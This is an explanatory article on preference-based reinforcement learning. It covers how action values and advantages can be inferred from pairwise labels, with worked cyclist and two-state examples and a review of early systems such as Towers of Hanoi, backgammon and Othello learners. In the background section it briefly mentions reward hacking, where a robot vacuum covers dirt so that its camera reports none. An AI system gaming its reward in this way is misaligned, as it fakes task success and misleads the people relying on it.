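# Learning a value function from pairwise preferences when the reward is unobserved, and using it to guide policy learning

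## Values, preferences and teachers: the background

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible over time. Many methods use a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from a situation, or from a choice in that situation. Programs normally estimate this function from observed rewards. In preference-based reinforcement learning, they have only judgements that one action or stretch of behaviour is better than another. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give practical reasons for using preferences. Designers often have to pick reward numbers arbitrarily, and a program may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera shows no dirt may cover the dirt up.

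Most researchers who use pairwise preferences first learn a reward function from them and then compute values from that function. One can also estimate the value function directly from the preferences and use it to guide a learner in place of a teacher who could score every action.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

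For example, a cyclist going home from the office can take the main road or the river path. The main road leads to a bridge in 10 minutes, and from there a single road leads home in 12. The river path leads to a park gate in 12 minutes. From the gate, the cyclist can get home by pushing the bike through the park in 12 minutes or riding round the edge in 6. The states are the places, the actions are the roads and paths, and the reward for each leg is minus the number of minutes it takes.

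A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and it may choose at random. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a short ride home $\gamma$ can be 1. Three quantities follow:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big],$$

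$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The state value $V$ is the expected return from a state under the policy. The action value $Q$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy afterwards. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is the expected gain or loss from taking $a$ instead of following the policy for that one step.

Suppose an experienced colleague, the teacher, always takes the main road from the office, but occasionally starts at the park gate and then pushes the bike through the park. The teacher's state value at the office is −22. The teacher's action value for the river path is −24, because after taking that path the teacher would push the bike through the park. The advantage of the river path is therefore −2. At the park gate, riding round the edge has an advantage of +6.

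The Bellman equation ties these values together from one step to the next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the average value of the actions the policy takes there. The river path's value of −24 is −12 for the path itself plus −12 for the teacher's way home from the gate.

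### When nobody observes a reward

A reward can be unobserved because it exists but is hidden from the learner. Researchers often take a task with a known reward and hide it during training. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use the hidden reward both to generate artificial preferences and to score the final policies. In the applications that motivate the work, there may be no reward to hide. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand. In such a case, the reward is a hidden quantity assumed to explain people's judgements, and only people watching the result can say whether training worked.

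A high score on a hidden reward can also be misleading. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in several standard recorded datasets with zero or another constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained with the true rewards, or better. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything from preferences.

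Instead of rewards, the learner gets preference labels, each recording that an annotator preferred one of two items. In the simplest case, the items are two actions in the same state, and the label has the form $(s, a^+, a^-)$. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) call this state-wise feedback in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) uses labels of the same form. Two actions are easy to show to an annotator but hard to compare well because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, judging an action's long-term merit requires knowing what will happen afterwards.

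The two items can also be state-action pairs from different states, such as taking the main road from the office and pushing the bike at the park gate. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) defines preferences over any set of outcomes, with the set of all state-action pairs as a special case. These labels show how good one situation is relative to another, which comparisons within a single state cannot show.

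Most often the items are segments, which are short runs of consecutive states and actions. The annotator sees some of the consequences, which makes the judgement easier, but the algorithm then has to work out which actions led to the preference. This is harder when the segments start in different states, because the annotator may have preferred the starting state and not the behaviour. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories from different initial states. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, published the same year, the segments generally started in different states, and training still succeeded on most tasks. A segment can also be a whole episode. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026), the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one binary label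 for the pair. A comparison of two actions is formally a comparison of segments one step long.

### From labels to scores

To learn anything numerical from such labels, a method needs an assumption about how they arise. Nearly all of them assume that each item $x$ has a hidden score $f(x)$ and that the probability of preferring one item depends on the difference in scores. The function that converts the difference into a probability is the link function. In the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, it is the logistic curve:

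$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(f(x) - f(y)\big) = \frac{e^{f(x)}}{e^{f(x)} + e^{f(y)}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

Fitting the scores means choosing $f$ so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, or equivalently minimising the cross-entropy loss

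$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -\sum_{(x,y,\mu)} \Big[\mu \log P(x \succ y) + (1-\mu)\log P(y \succ x)\Big],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $x$, 0 if the annotator preferred $y$, and one half for a tie. A model that gives $x$ a probability of 0.88 pays a loss of about 0.13 when the annotator agrees and about 2.13 when the annotator does not. Christiano and colleagues added an allowance for carelessness, a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, so that the predicted probability never rises above 0.95 however lopsided the comparison. Because only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and this is the simplest of several things that labels leave undetermined.

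In this model, $f$ could stand for a reward, a sum of rewards, an action value or an advantage, and the loss has the same form in every case.

### The two-stage route

The usual approach defines $f$ as a sum of rewards and trains in two stages. It first fits a reward model to the comparisons, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues extended this to deep neural networks. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, scored each clip by adding up a network's predicted reward over its steps, and fitted the network with the loss above. While the network was being fitted, a standard algorithm trained a policy to maximise the predicted reward, and the policy's latest behaviour supplied new clips to compare. They used 700 human comparisons for the simulated robotics tasks, and across the experiments annotators gave feedback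 on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment. Shin and colleagues carried out both stages using only recorded data. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) also alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, with a vision-language model in place of the annotator.

On this route, the reinforcement learning algorithm computes a value function only at a late stage, from the predicted rewards. Any error in the reward model passes into the value function and then into the policy, which Khorasani and colleagues give as a reason for avoiding the intermediate step. There is also a more basic difference between knowing the reward and knowing the value. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied learners that imitate an expert without observing rewards, and proved that even exact knowledge of the reward function is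 not enough for efficient learning once a task has two steps. A reward function identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. In their construction, the learner has to discover those actions more or less state by state, although the expert's action value already contains this information.

Values are still not easy to get, despite that result. To give labels that reveal action values, an annotator needs an opinion about the future, which isn't necessary for judging a one-second clip by what happens in it.

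### How a teacher's values guide a learner

A learner with an action-value function can pick the highest-valued action in each state. If the values are those of an existing policy, this is one step of policy improvement. Policy iteration repeats this step, recomputing the values for each new policy. Other methods shift probability towards high-value actions gradually.

The reason that a teacher's values are useful to somebody else is a short identity, the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave the version that most later papers cite, though Viano and colleagues trace it back to Howard in 1960. Write $T$ for the teacher's policy and $L$ for the learner's. Then

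$$V^{L}(s_0) - V^{T}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{L}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t A^{T}(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The learner's gain over the teacher equals the discounted sum of the teacher's advantages for the actions the learner takes in the states it visits.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a compact version of the proof, which needs only the Bellman equation. Along the learner's path, the expected advantage at step $t$ is the expectation of $r_t + \gamma V^T(s_{t+1}) - V^T(s_t)$. When we multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and sum over the steps, the term $\gamma^{t+1}V^T(s_{t+1})$ from each step cancels with the same term, subtracted, in the next. With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, the last leftover term goes to zero. The sum is therefore the learner's expected return, $V^L(s_0)$, minus $V^T(s_0)$.

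The cyclist example illustrates this. A learner who takes the river path and then rides round the park has teacher's advantages of −2 and +6. These add up to +4, which matches the four minutes the learner saves by getting home in 18 minutes instead of the teacher's 22.

If the learner chooses the action with the highest teacher action value in every state, it does at least as well as the teacher. The highest value in a state cannot be below the average value of the teacher's own choices there, so every advantage in the sum is zero or more. The learner does strictly better if it ever reaches a state where the highest value is above that average. This argument uses only the order of the actions within each state, so comparisons might be enough, since they convey order more readily than the size of the values.

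The guarantee does not extend to the best possible policy. A learner that ranks actions by the teacher's action values leaves the office by the main road and takes 22 minutes, as the teacher does, because the main road's value of −22 is higher than the park's −24. From the park gate, the learner is 6 minutes faster than the teacher. It finds the 18-minute route from the office only if someone recomputes the values using the learner's behaviour at the gate instead of the teacher's.

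Kakade and Langford quote a standard bound on how much errors in state values can hurt a policy that acts greedily on them. If no estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, that is $198\varepsilon$, which is a weak guarantee. Since the lemma adds up advantages over the states the learner visits, a ranking that is accurate only in the states the teacher usually visits may fail in the ones the learner reaches.

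Viano and colleagues offer some evidence that action values are a good guide for policy learning in practice. Their algorithm, OVI, fits action values to the actions an expert chooses in the states the learner reaches. On four simulated control tasks, the expert was a network with 64 units per layer and the learners had between 2 and 64. Methods that copied the expert's actions did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI still performed well with 2. Apparently, a small network could represent enough about which actions were good even when it couldn't reproduce everything the expert did. However, OVI learns from the expert's actions, not from preference labels. Older methods such as AggreVaTe assume that the learner can observe the expert's action values, and Viano and colleagues say it is unclear how to estimate those values directly when the learner sees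 no rewards. Pairwise comparisons are one possible way to do so.

### What a label might measure

Whether they can fill it depends on what the annotator had in mind. Researchers have proposed several hidden scores that could underlie a preference, and the cyclist's first leg distinguishes some of them. In the table, a star marks values under an optimal policy, which takes the cyclist round the edge of the park.

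| Candidate meaning | Score of a compared item | Main road | River path | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action value | $Q^T(s,a)$: this action, then the teacher's policy | −22 | −24 | main road |
| Optimal action value | $Q^*(s,a)$: this action, then the best policy | −22 | −18 | river path |
| Partial return | $\sum_t r_t$: rewards inside the segment only | −10 | −12 | main road |
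| Regret (lower is better) | $\sum_t [V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)]$: shortfall from optimal choices | 4 | 0 | river path |

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues define an action preference in the first of these ways, with a stated policy choosing every action after the first. Khorasani and colleagues base their main theorem on a variant of the optimal action value that adds a bonus for keeping the policy random. Christiano and colleagues assume partial return in their reward model, and Knox and colleagues proposed regret as a replacement. Within a single state, regret and the optimal action value always rank actions the same way, because they differ by a constant and a sign, but across states their rankings can differ. *SP3O* (2026) places its model between partial return and regret by including a version of the action value without assuming that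 annotators can estimate advantages.

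## A worked example: what comparisons reveal about action values

A task with two states and four actions is small enough to follow from the labels to the final policy. In state 0, the action "safe" gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while "detour" gives 0 and leads to state 1. In state 1, "left" gives 0.5 and "right" gives 3, and both end the task. There is no discounting. The teacher takes the detour and then goes left, for a total reward of 0.5. The best policy goes right after the detour, for a total of 3.

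### One pair, opposite majorities

Suppose that many annotators compare safe with detour, and that their labels follow the logistic link. The share who choose safe depends on what they have in mind:

| What the label measures | Safe | Detour | Difference | Probability of preferring safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's action value | 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | σ(0.5) = 0.62 |
| Optimal action value | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | −2 | σ(−2) = 0.12 |
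| Immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | σ(1) = 0.73 |

Annotators who expect the teacher to go left after the detour mostly choose safe, while those who expect the best continuation choose the detour nearly nine times in ten. If a dataset pools equal numbers of both, safe wins 37% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of −0.53 and matches neither group's gap.

When a segment is one step long, its partial return is its immediate reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the discount factor then has no effect on the learned reward function, because the label does not reflect anything after that step.

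The three meanings agree in state 1 because both actions end the task, so an action's value is its reward. Right beats left with probability σ(2.5) = 0.92 under all three. The meanings differ only where an action has later consequences.

### Improving on the teacher

The labels could instead measure the teacher's action values, as *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) assumes for an expert who compares actions. With enough of these labels, the learner finds that safe beats detour in state 0 and right beats left in state 1. Choosing the winner in each state is one step of policy improvement. The learner then takes safe and earns 1, more than the teacher's 0.5 but well short of 3.

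The performance difference lemma gives the same figure, since the learner's gain equals the teacher's advantage for safe, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But the learner would have earned 3 by keeping the detour and changing only the teacher's choice in state 1. The detour's score, like that of the cyclist's river path, was based on the teacher choosing what came next.

If the reference is instead the learner's own policy, the detour is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and safe is still worth 1. Annotators who judge each action by how the learner would continue then prefer the detour with probability 0.88. The learner switches to the detour and earns 3, and another round leaves its policy unchanged. This is policy iteration, and Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy is optimal if a round doesn't change it.

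A single round is only a local improvement because it evaluates each action as if the rest of the policy stayed the same, and the resulting shortfall can be large. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies programs that build an output one choice at a time, such as labelling the words of a sentence. In one example, two first actions lead to losses of 1 and 1 + ε when a mediocre teacher makes the remaining choices, so the learner picks the action with loss 1. The other action would have led to a much lower loss if the learner had made the remaining choices itself. The paper's algorithm therefore finishes some trial runs with the teacher's policy and others with the learner's.

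They call a policy locally optimal if changing any single decision would not improve its performance. In the two-state task, a learner can get stuck at such a policy if nobody collects labels in state 1. Suppose it has switched to safe but still makes the teacher's choice, left, in state 1. Changing safe to detour would lower its return from 1 to 0.5, and changing left to right would make no difference because the policy never reaches state 1. To raise its return to 3, the learner needs comparisons from that state.

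A learner can also carry out the second round with the original labels, if it knows the sizes of the teacher's advantages and where each action leads. The advantages add up to 0.5 for safe and to 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for the detour followed by right, so the detour followed by right is the best path. Knowing only the order of the actions in each state wouldn't be enough. If right were only 0.1 better than left, the order would be the same, but safe would be the best choice.

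### What the labels determine

To recover sizes, we need to allow for how noisy the annotators are. Let $\tau$ be the noise level, so that a larger $\tau$ brings every probability closer to one half. Then

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\tau}\right), \qquad Q(s,a)-Q(s,b) = \tau \log\frac{P(a \succ b \mid s)}{P(b \succ a \mid s)}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, a 62% share for safe gives a gap of 0.5, and a 92% share for right gives a gap of 2.5. These are two equations for four unknown action values. Adding 10 to both values in state 1 would not change the probability of any label within a state. Rawat and Rust find the same limit with people's observed choices, which reveal only differences within a state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds it with an expert's demonstrations. Its method ranks the actions in each state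 correctly, but scores from different states can't be compared because each state's scores include an unknown constant.

The constant has no effect when the learner picks the highest-scoring action in each state, but it matters when scores are added along a path, as they are when fitted scores serve as rewards. Suppose the fitted scores are 0.5 for safe, 0 for detour, 0 for left and 2.5 for right. Detour followed by right totals 2.5, compared with 0.5 for safe. Subtracting 3 from both scores in state 1 fits the within-state labels equally well, but it lowers that total to −0.5, so safe now scores higher. Setting the score of the teacher's own action to zero in each state removes the problem, but this requires knowing what the teacher does there.

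The scale depends on the noise level. A 62% share fits a gap of 0.5 with $\tau = 1$ and a gap of 5 with $\tau = 10$. It also fits annotators who judge by immediate reward, where the gap is 1, with $\tau = 2$. Labels from state 1 can separate these annotators from those who judge by the teacher's action value, because only 78% of them would choose right there, instead of 92%. This works only if the annotators are equally noisy in both states.

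Comparisons reveal the size of the gap between two action values only because annotators make mistakes. An annotator who never erred would choose safe every time, whether it was better by 0.5 or by 500. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, when returns are compared, labels with logistic noise determine the reward more closely than error-free labels, which reveal only an ordering. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data.

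### Comparisons across states

Comparing actions from different states can sometimes fix the constants. Two actions are connected if a chain of comparisons links them. *Semiparametric plug-in estimation, sup-norm risk bounds, marginal optimization, and inference* (2025) explains that, in the Bradley-Terry model, each connected group needs one extra condition to determine its scores. Here, comparisons within states leave two groups, one for each state, and so two free constants. If annotators also compare safe in state 0 with left in state 1, the groups join and only one constant is left. Knowing that safe gives a reward of 1 then determines all four values.

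This works if the labels measure total future reward under the teacher's policy, but not if they measure advantage. Suppose the detour costs 2 and both payments in state 1 rise by 2. Every route then earns the same total as before and every advantage stays the same, but the value of state 1 rises by 2. If annotators judge by total future reward, their probability of preferring safe to left falls from σ(1 − 0.5) = 0.62 to σ(1 − 2.5) = 0.18. If they judge by the teacher's advantage, the scores are 0.5 and 0 in both versions of the task, so the probability stays at 0.62. We therefore can't learn how valuable a state is from advantage labels, however many we collect.

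Outside knowledge can determine the rewards instead. Rawat and Rust describe a common approach that uses an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the researcher already knows. In the two-state task, knowing the payments for safe and left would be enough. If the assumed reward for an anchor action is wrong, the model still fits every observed choice perfectly but gives the wrong rewards, and its predictions may fail if the task changes.

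### When order is enough and when size matters

A learner that can choose separately in each state needs only the order of the actions. Sekhari and colleagues rely on this, so their learner can find the action that maximizes the teacher's action value without learning that value.

Real policies usually can't choose freely in every state. A small network may treat two states alike even though they call for different actions. Suppose the learner has two buttons and must press the same one in both states. Button A means safe in state 0 and left in state 1, while button B means detour in state 0 and right in state 1. By the teacher's action values, each button is wrong in one state, so counting mistakes gives a tie. But A's mistake lowers the action value by 2.5, and B's lowers it by only 0.5. The actual return is 1 for A and 3 for B, so B is the right choice.

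Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014), in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, handle such cases by weighting each mistake by the gap between the two actions:

$$L(\pi) = \sum_i \big|Q(s_i,a)-Q(s_i,b)\big| \;\mathbb{1}\big[\pi(s_i)\ \text{is the worse action}\big].$$

This trade-off depends only on the ratio of the gaps, so an unknown noise level cancels out if it is the same in every state.

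For language models, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always pick the best model from a restricted set. In their illustration, one model is better on two prompts by 0.2 each, while the other is better on a third by 100 because it avoids a dangerous medical error. Counting wins selects the first model, although the second is better overall. The restriction also arises in practice. When they trained a language model on preferences and tracked 100 validation examples, the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of them, although the average loss fell.

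They also doubt that the frequency of choices is a good measure of an improvement's size. Nearly everyone will prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both improvements about the same gap. This is a strong objection to inferring importance from choices, and collecting more choices would not answer it. They propose asking annotators how much money they would pay for the better response. On held-out examples, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone. The test gives the first model an advantage because it was trained on the quantity being predicted, but the result suggests that the amounts contain information that the choices lack.

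A less direct approach uses signs of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) treats faster answers as stronger preferences, comparing response times only within groups such as one annotator's answers. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit using 61–83% of the data.

### How many labels a gap needs

The gap also determines how many labels it takes to find the better action. Suppose each label independently favours it with probability $p$. Among $n$ labels, the number of correct ones has mean $np$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The majority is right about 95% of the time when the mean is 1.645 standard deviations above $n/2$, which gives

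$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\, p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

When safe is compared with detour under the teacher's action values, the gap is 0.5 and $p = 0.6225$. The formula gives 2.706 × 0.2350 / 0.0150 ≈ 42.4, so about 43 labels are needed.

For right against left, the gap is 2.5 and $p = 0.924$. The approximation is poor for so few labels, but we can count the cases directly. One label is right 92% of the time, which is just too low, and two labels can tie. With three, the majority is right with probability

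$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.789 + 0.194 \approx 0.98.$$

Three labels are therefore enough. For small gaps, the formula is roughly 10.8 divided by the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 needs more than 1,000 labels. Sekhari and colleagues prove a bound on the number of queries their learner makes, which grows in the same way as the gap shrinks.

When two actions have similar values, it takes many labels to tell which is better, but choosing the wrong one loses little. Farahmand and colleagues make this point about estimated action values, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel. With one label per state, the learner picks the worse action in state 0 with probability 0.38, and that mistake loses 0.5 by the teacher's action values, for an expected loss of 0.19. In state 1, the probability is 0.076 and the loss is 2.5, which again gives 0.19. Requiring 95% reliability in every state would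 use most of the labels where mistakes lose the least value.

The order of the questions also affects how many labels are needed. It takes 43 labels in state 0 to establish that safe beats the detour if the teacher continues, and the second round then overturns that result. By then the detour is ahead by 2, and three labels give the right majority 96% of the time. Settling state 1 first with three labels, and then asking about state 0 with the learner's continuation in mind, would take six labels in total instead of 49. However, annotators would have to judge the detour by what the learner will do next, when they may know only what the teacher would do.

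All of these counts assume independent mistakes, but one person who answers the same question 43 times will probably give much the same answer each time. Whitfill and Slocum also note that real preference datasets typically compare each pair of responses only once. A method then has to pool labels from similar states and actions, so the accuracy of its estimated gaps is limited by how well it identifies which ones are similar.

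## Early systems: ranking game positions and ranking actions

Programs that play games or solve puzzles often score every position they could reach and move to the best one. The scoring function is called an evaluation function, and it serves as a state value function. Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, distinguished two sources of information for training one. The first is future payoff, the outcome that follows a position. The second is an expert's choice among alternatives, which a program can take from a book of recorded games or request from the expert directly. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs of the 1960s had already used both.

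Temporal-difference learning uses the first source. After each step, it moves the value of the current position closer to the value implied by the next one, as the Bellman equation requires. The second source gives only an order, but that is enough to pick the best position. Infinitely many functions put the positions in the right order, so Utgoff and Clouse expected one of them to be easier to find than the single function with the right values.

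### From a chosen move to inequalities

Suppose an expert can move to position B, C or D and chooses C. If the evaluation function is $H$, this choice gives two inequalities, $H(C) > H(B)$ and $H(C) > H(D)$. It does not determine whether B is better than D.

Utgoff and Clouse described each position $x$ by a list of features $F(x)$ and made the evaluation a weighted sum, $H(x) = w \cdot F(x)$. The first inequality then becomes

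$$w \cdot \big(F(C) - F(B)\big) > 0.$$

The features are known, so only the weights $w$ have to be found. Standard algorithms for separating two classes of points can search for weights that satisfy many such inequalities at once.

In their experiments, the number stood for remaining cost, so a preferred state $x$ had to score lower than a rejected state $y$. When the weights violated this, the program changed them just enough to make the difference −1:

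$$w \leftarrow w + c\,d, \qquad d = F(x) - F(y), \qquad c = \frac{-1 - w\cdot d}{d \cdot d}.$$

For example, let $d = (1, -1)$ and $w = (0.8, 0.3)$. The difference in score is 0.5, which has the wrong sign. The formula gives $c = -0.75$, so the new weights are $(0.05, 1.05)$ and the difference becomes −1. The target of −1 is a convention, since any negative number would satisfy the inequality. The scores therefore show which state the expert would choose, but not how much better it is.

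### Experiments with the Towers of Hanoi

Utgoff and Clouse tested their learners on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The features were simple facts, such as whether the largest disk was on the goal peg. The expert was a program that found the best move by exhaustive search. They trained one learner on payoff, one on the expert's choices and one on both.

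| Training information | Weight corrections with 3, 4 and 5 disks | Questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Future payoff | 1,308; 10,301; failed | none |
| Expert's choices | 5; 9; 11 | 7; 30; 31 |
| Both | 35; 131; 409 | 6; 14; 24 |

The large gap in the number of corrections exaggerates the advantage of expert choices. The payoff learner removed only a tenth of the error with each correction, while the choice learner removed all of it. Each answer from the expert also gave several inequalities and relied on a search that the table doesn't include.

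The result with five disks is better evidence. The payoff learner never solved the puzzle optimally, and its weights cycled, because no weighted sum of these features gives the right distance to the goal for every state. No weighted sum orders the states perfectly either, but the learner trained on choices got close enough to a perfect order to find the shortest solution.

The third learner applied both correction rules to the same weights. The rules are compatible here because true distances are whole numbers and the shortest solution is unique, so the expert's choice is at least one move closer to the goal than the alternatives. This learner queried the expert only when its last temporal-difference error was above 0.9. Its queries were frequent at first and became less so as its values improved, and it needed fewer than the learner trained on choices alone.

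Utgoff and Clouse suggested that this arrangement could also cope with a fallible expert, since later payoffs would correct what the learner had picked up from bad advice. They also noted that if the errors grew again for a while, the learner would go back to the expert and might relearn the mistake. Their simulated expert always chose the best move, so the experiments tested neither possibility.

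### One score for every position

The method assumes that a single number per position can explain the expert's choices. If an expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers exist.

A network that compares two positions can produce circular preferences, ranking A over B, B over C, and C over A, even if the expert never does. Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, designed a backgammon network that could not do this. It had two matching halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number, and its output depended on the difference between the two numbers. Tesauro chose comparisons on the grounds that experts don't think in absolute scores, so asking for scores produces poor data.

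The training data came from games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose Tesauro's move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier network trained on numerical scores of moves. The new network had about 300 weights instead of 8,000. It also won 64% of its games against a commercial program, up from 59%. The two networks also differed in how they described the board, so training on comparisons may not account for the whole improvement.

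### When the experts disagree

Utgoff and Clouse ran into the problem of combining the two sources while working on the board game Othello. Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, later compared the sources on the same game using human players' moves. They trained on 1,000 French league games and tested on another 1,000, turning each move into comparisons between the position the player chose and each available alternative.

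With human data, the inequalities cannot all hold, because different players make different moves from the same position, especially early in the game. A rule that fully corrects every violation would keep changing the weights back and forth. Runarsson and Lucas used a support vector machine, which penalises violations but tolerates some. They also tried removing positions where simulated games showed no clearly best move, but this did not improve predictions.

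Their best program predicted 53% of the players' moves and beat every opponent in a league of 17 programs. A temporal-difference method trained on the same games with the same features did much worse. With simple features, the temporal-difference method learned that corners are valuable but not that the squares next to them are dangerous, while the program trained on comparisons learned both. A version of the Bradley-Terry model did slightly better than comparison training with the simple features and clearly worse with the richer ones.

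However, predicting experts' moves is different from playing well. Another of the strongest programs in the league made very different moves from the human players. The best comparison-trained program was also worse than its closest rival at exploiting weak opponents. Runarsson and Lucas suggest this was because it had learned only from games between strong players, and so had seen few of the positions that poor play leads to.

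The method can use noisy labels because it tolerates violated inequalities. However, it does not model how labeling mistakes arise, so it cannot use the amount of disagreement among labels to estimate differences in value.

### Ranking actions by trying them out

Choosing a move by scoring positions requires knowing where each move leads. This is easy in a board game but often not elsewhere. A policy that ranks the actions themselves does not need this knowledge when it acts. Fürnkranz and colleagues developed a way to learn such rankings, called preference-based policy iteration:

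1. Choose a set of sample states and start with a random policy.
2. In each state, try each action and then follow the current policy to the end. Repeat this several times, because chance may affect the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes for each pair of actions. If a statistical test favours one of them, record a preference label.
4. Train a ranker on the labels, so that it can order the actions in states outside the sample.
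5. Make the top-ranked action in each state the new policy and return to step 2.

The ranker contains a separate model for each pair of actions, so 17 actions require 136 models. Each model splits one vote between its two actions, and the action with the most votes ranks first.

When rewards exist, the labels in step 3 compare action values under the learner's current policy, so the loop is a form of policy iteration, the method that reached a return of 3 in the two-state task.

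Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested the method on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and rocking an underpowered car out of a valley. They used tasks with ordinary numerical rewards so that they could compare the method with an older version of policy iteration, which trains a classifier to name the best action in each state. The classifier learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others, whereas the ranker can learn from any pair with a clear winner, even if both actions are poor.

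This made a large difference when there were many similar actions. With three possible forces on the cart, the older method could use 59% of the sampled states and the new one 74%. With nine, the figures were 27% and 78%. As the number of actions grew, the older method's best success rate fell, while the new method's stayed about the same. The success rate also fell for a third version, which trained the ranker only on comparisons that involved a clear best action, so the improvement came from the additional comparisons and not from the change of learning algorithm.

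### Comparing treatments without a score

In these tasks, the program still compared numbers. The second experiment did without them. It used an existing simulation of chemotherapy in which a patient receives one of four doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic, and the risk of death rises with both tumour size and toxicity. Earlier researchers had trained a policy on this simulation with a reward function that needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues considered that number arbitrary and replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment:

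- If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better.
- If the patient survives both, one is better if it does at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size, and strictly better on one of them.
- Otherwise, the rule expresses no preference.

If a patient's tumour size and toxicity both start at 1, a dose of 0.7 in the first month shrinks the tumour by 0.09 and raises toxicity by 0.34. A dose of 0.4 lets the tumour grow by 0.27 and lowers toxicity by 0.02. Neither dose is better on both measures after one month, and the rule doesn't define how to weigh toxicity against tumour size, as a reward function would have to.

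The program compared ten pairs of simulated treatments for each pair of doses and recorded a label if one dose won significantly more often. It trained on 1,000 simulated patients, and Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the result on 200 new ones. The learned policy had a lower death rate than the four constant doses and a policy that chose doses at random. No random assignment of patients to the constant doses would have beaten it on both average toxicity and average tumour size. The result shows that the method can work without a reward function, but it is not evidence about real treatment because the simulation does not represent any particular cancer.

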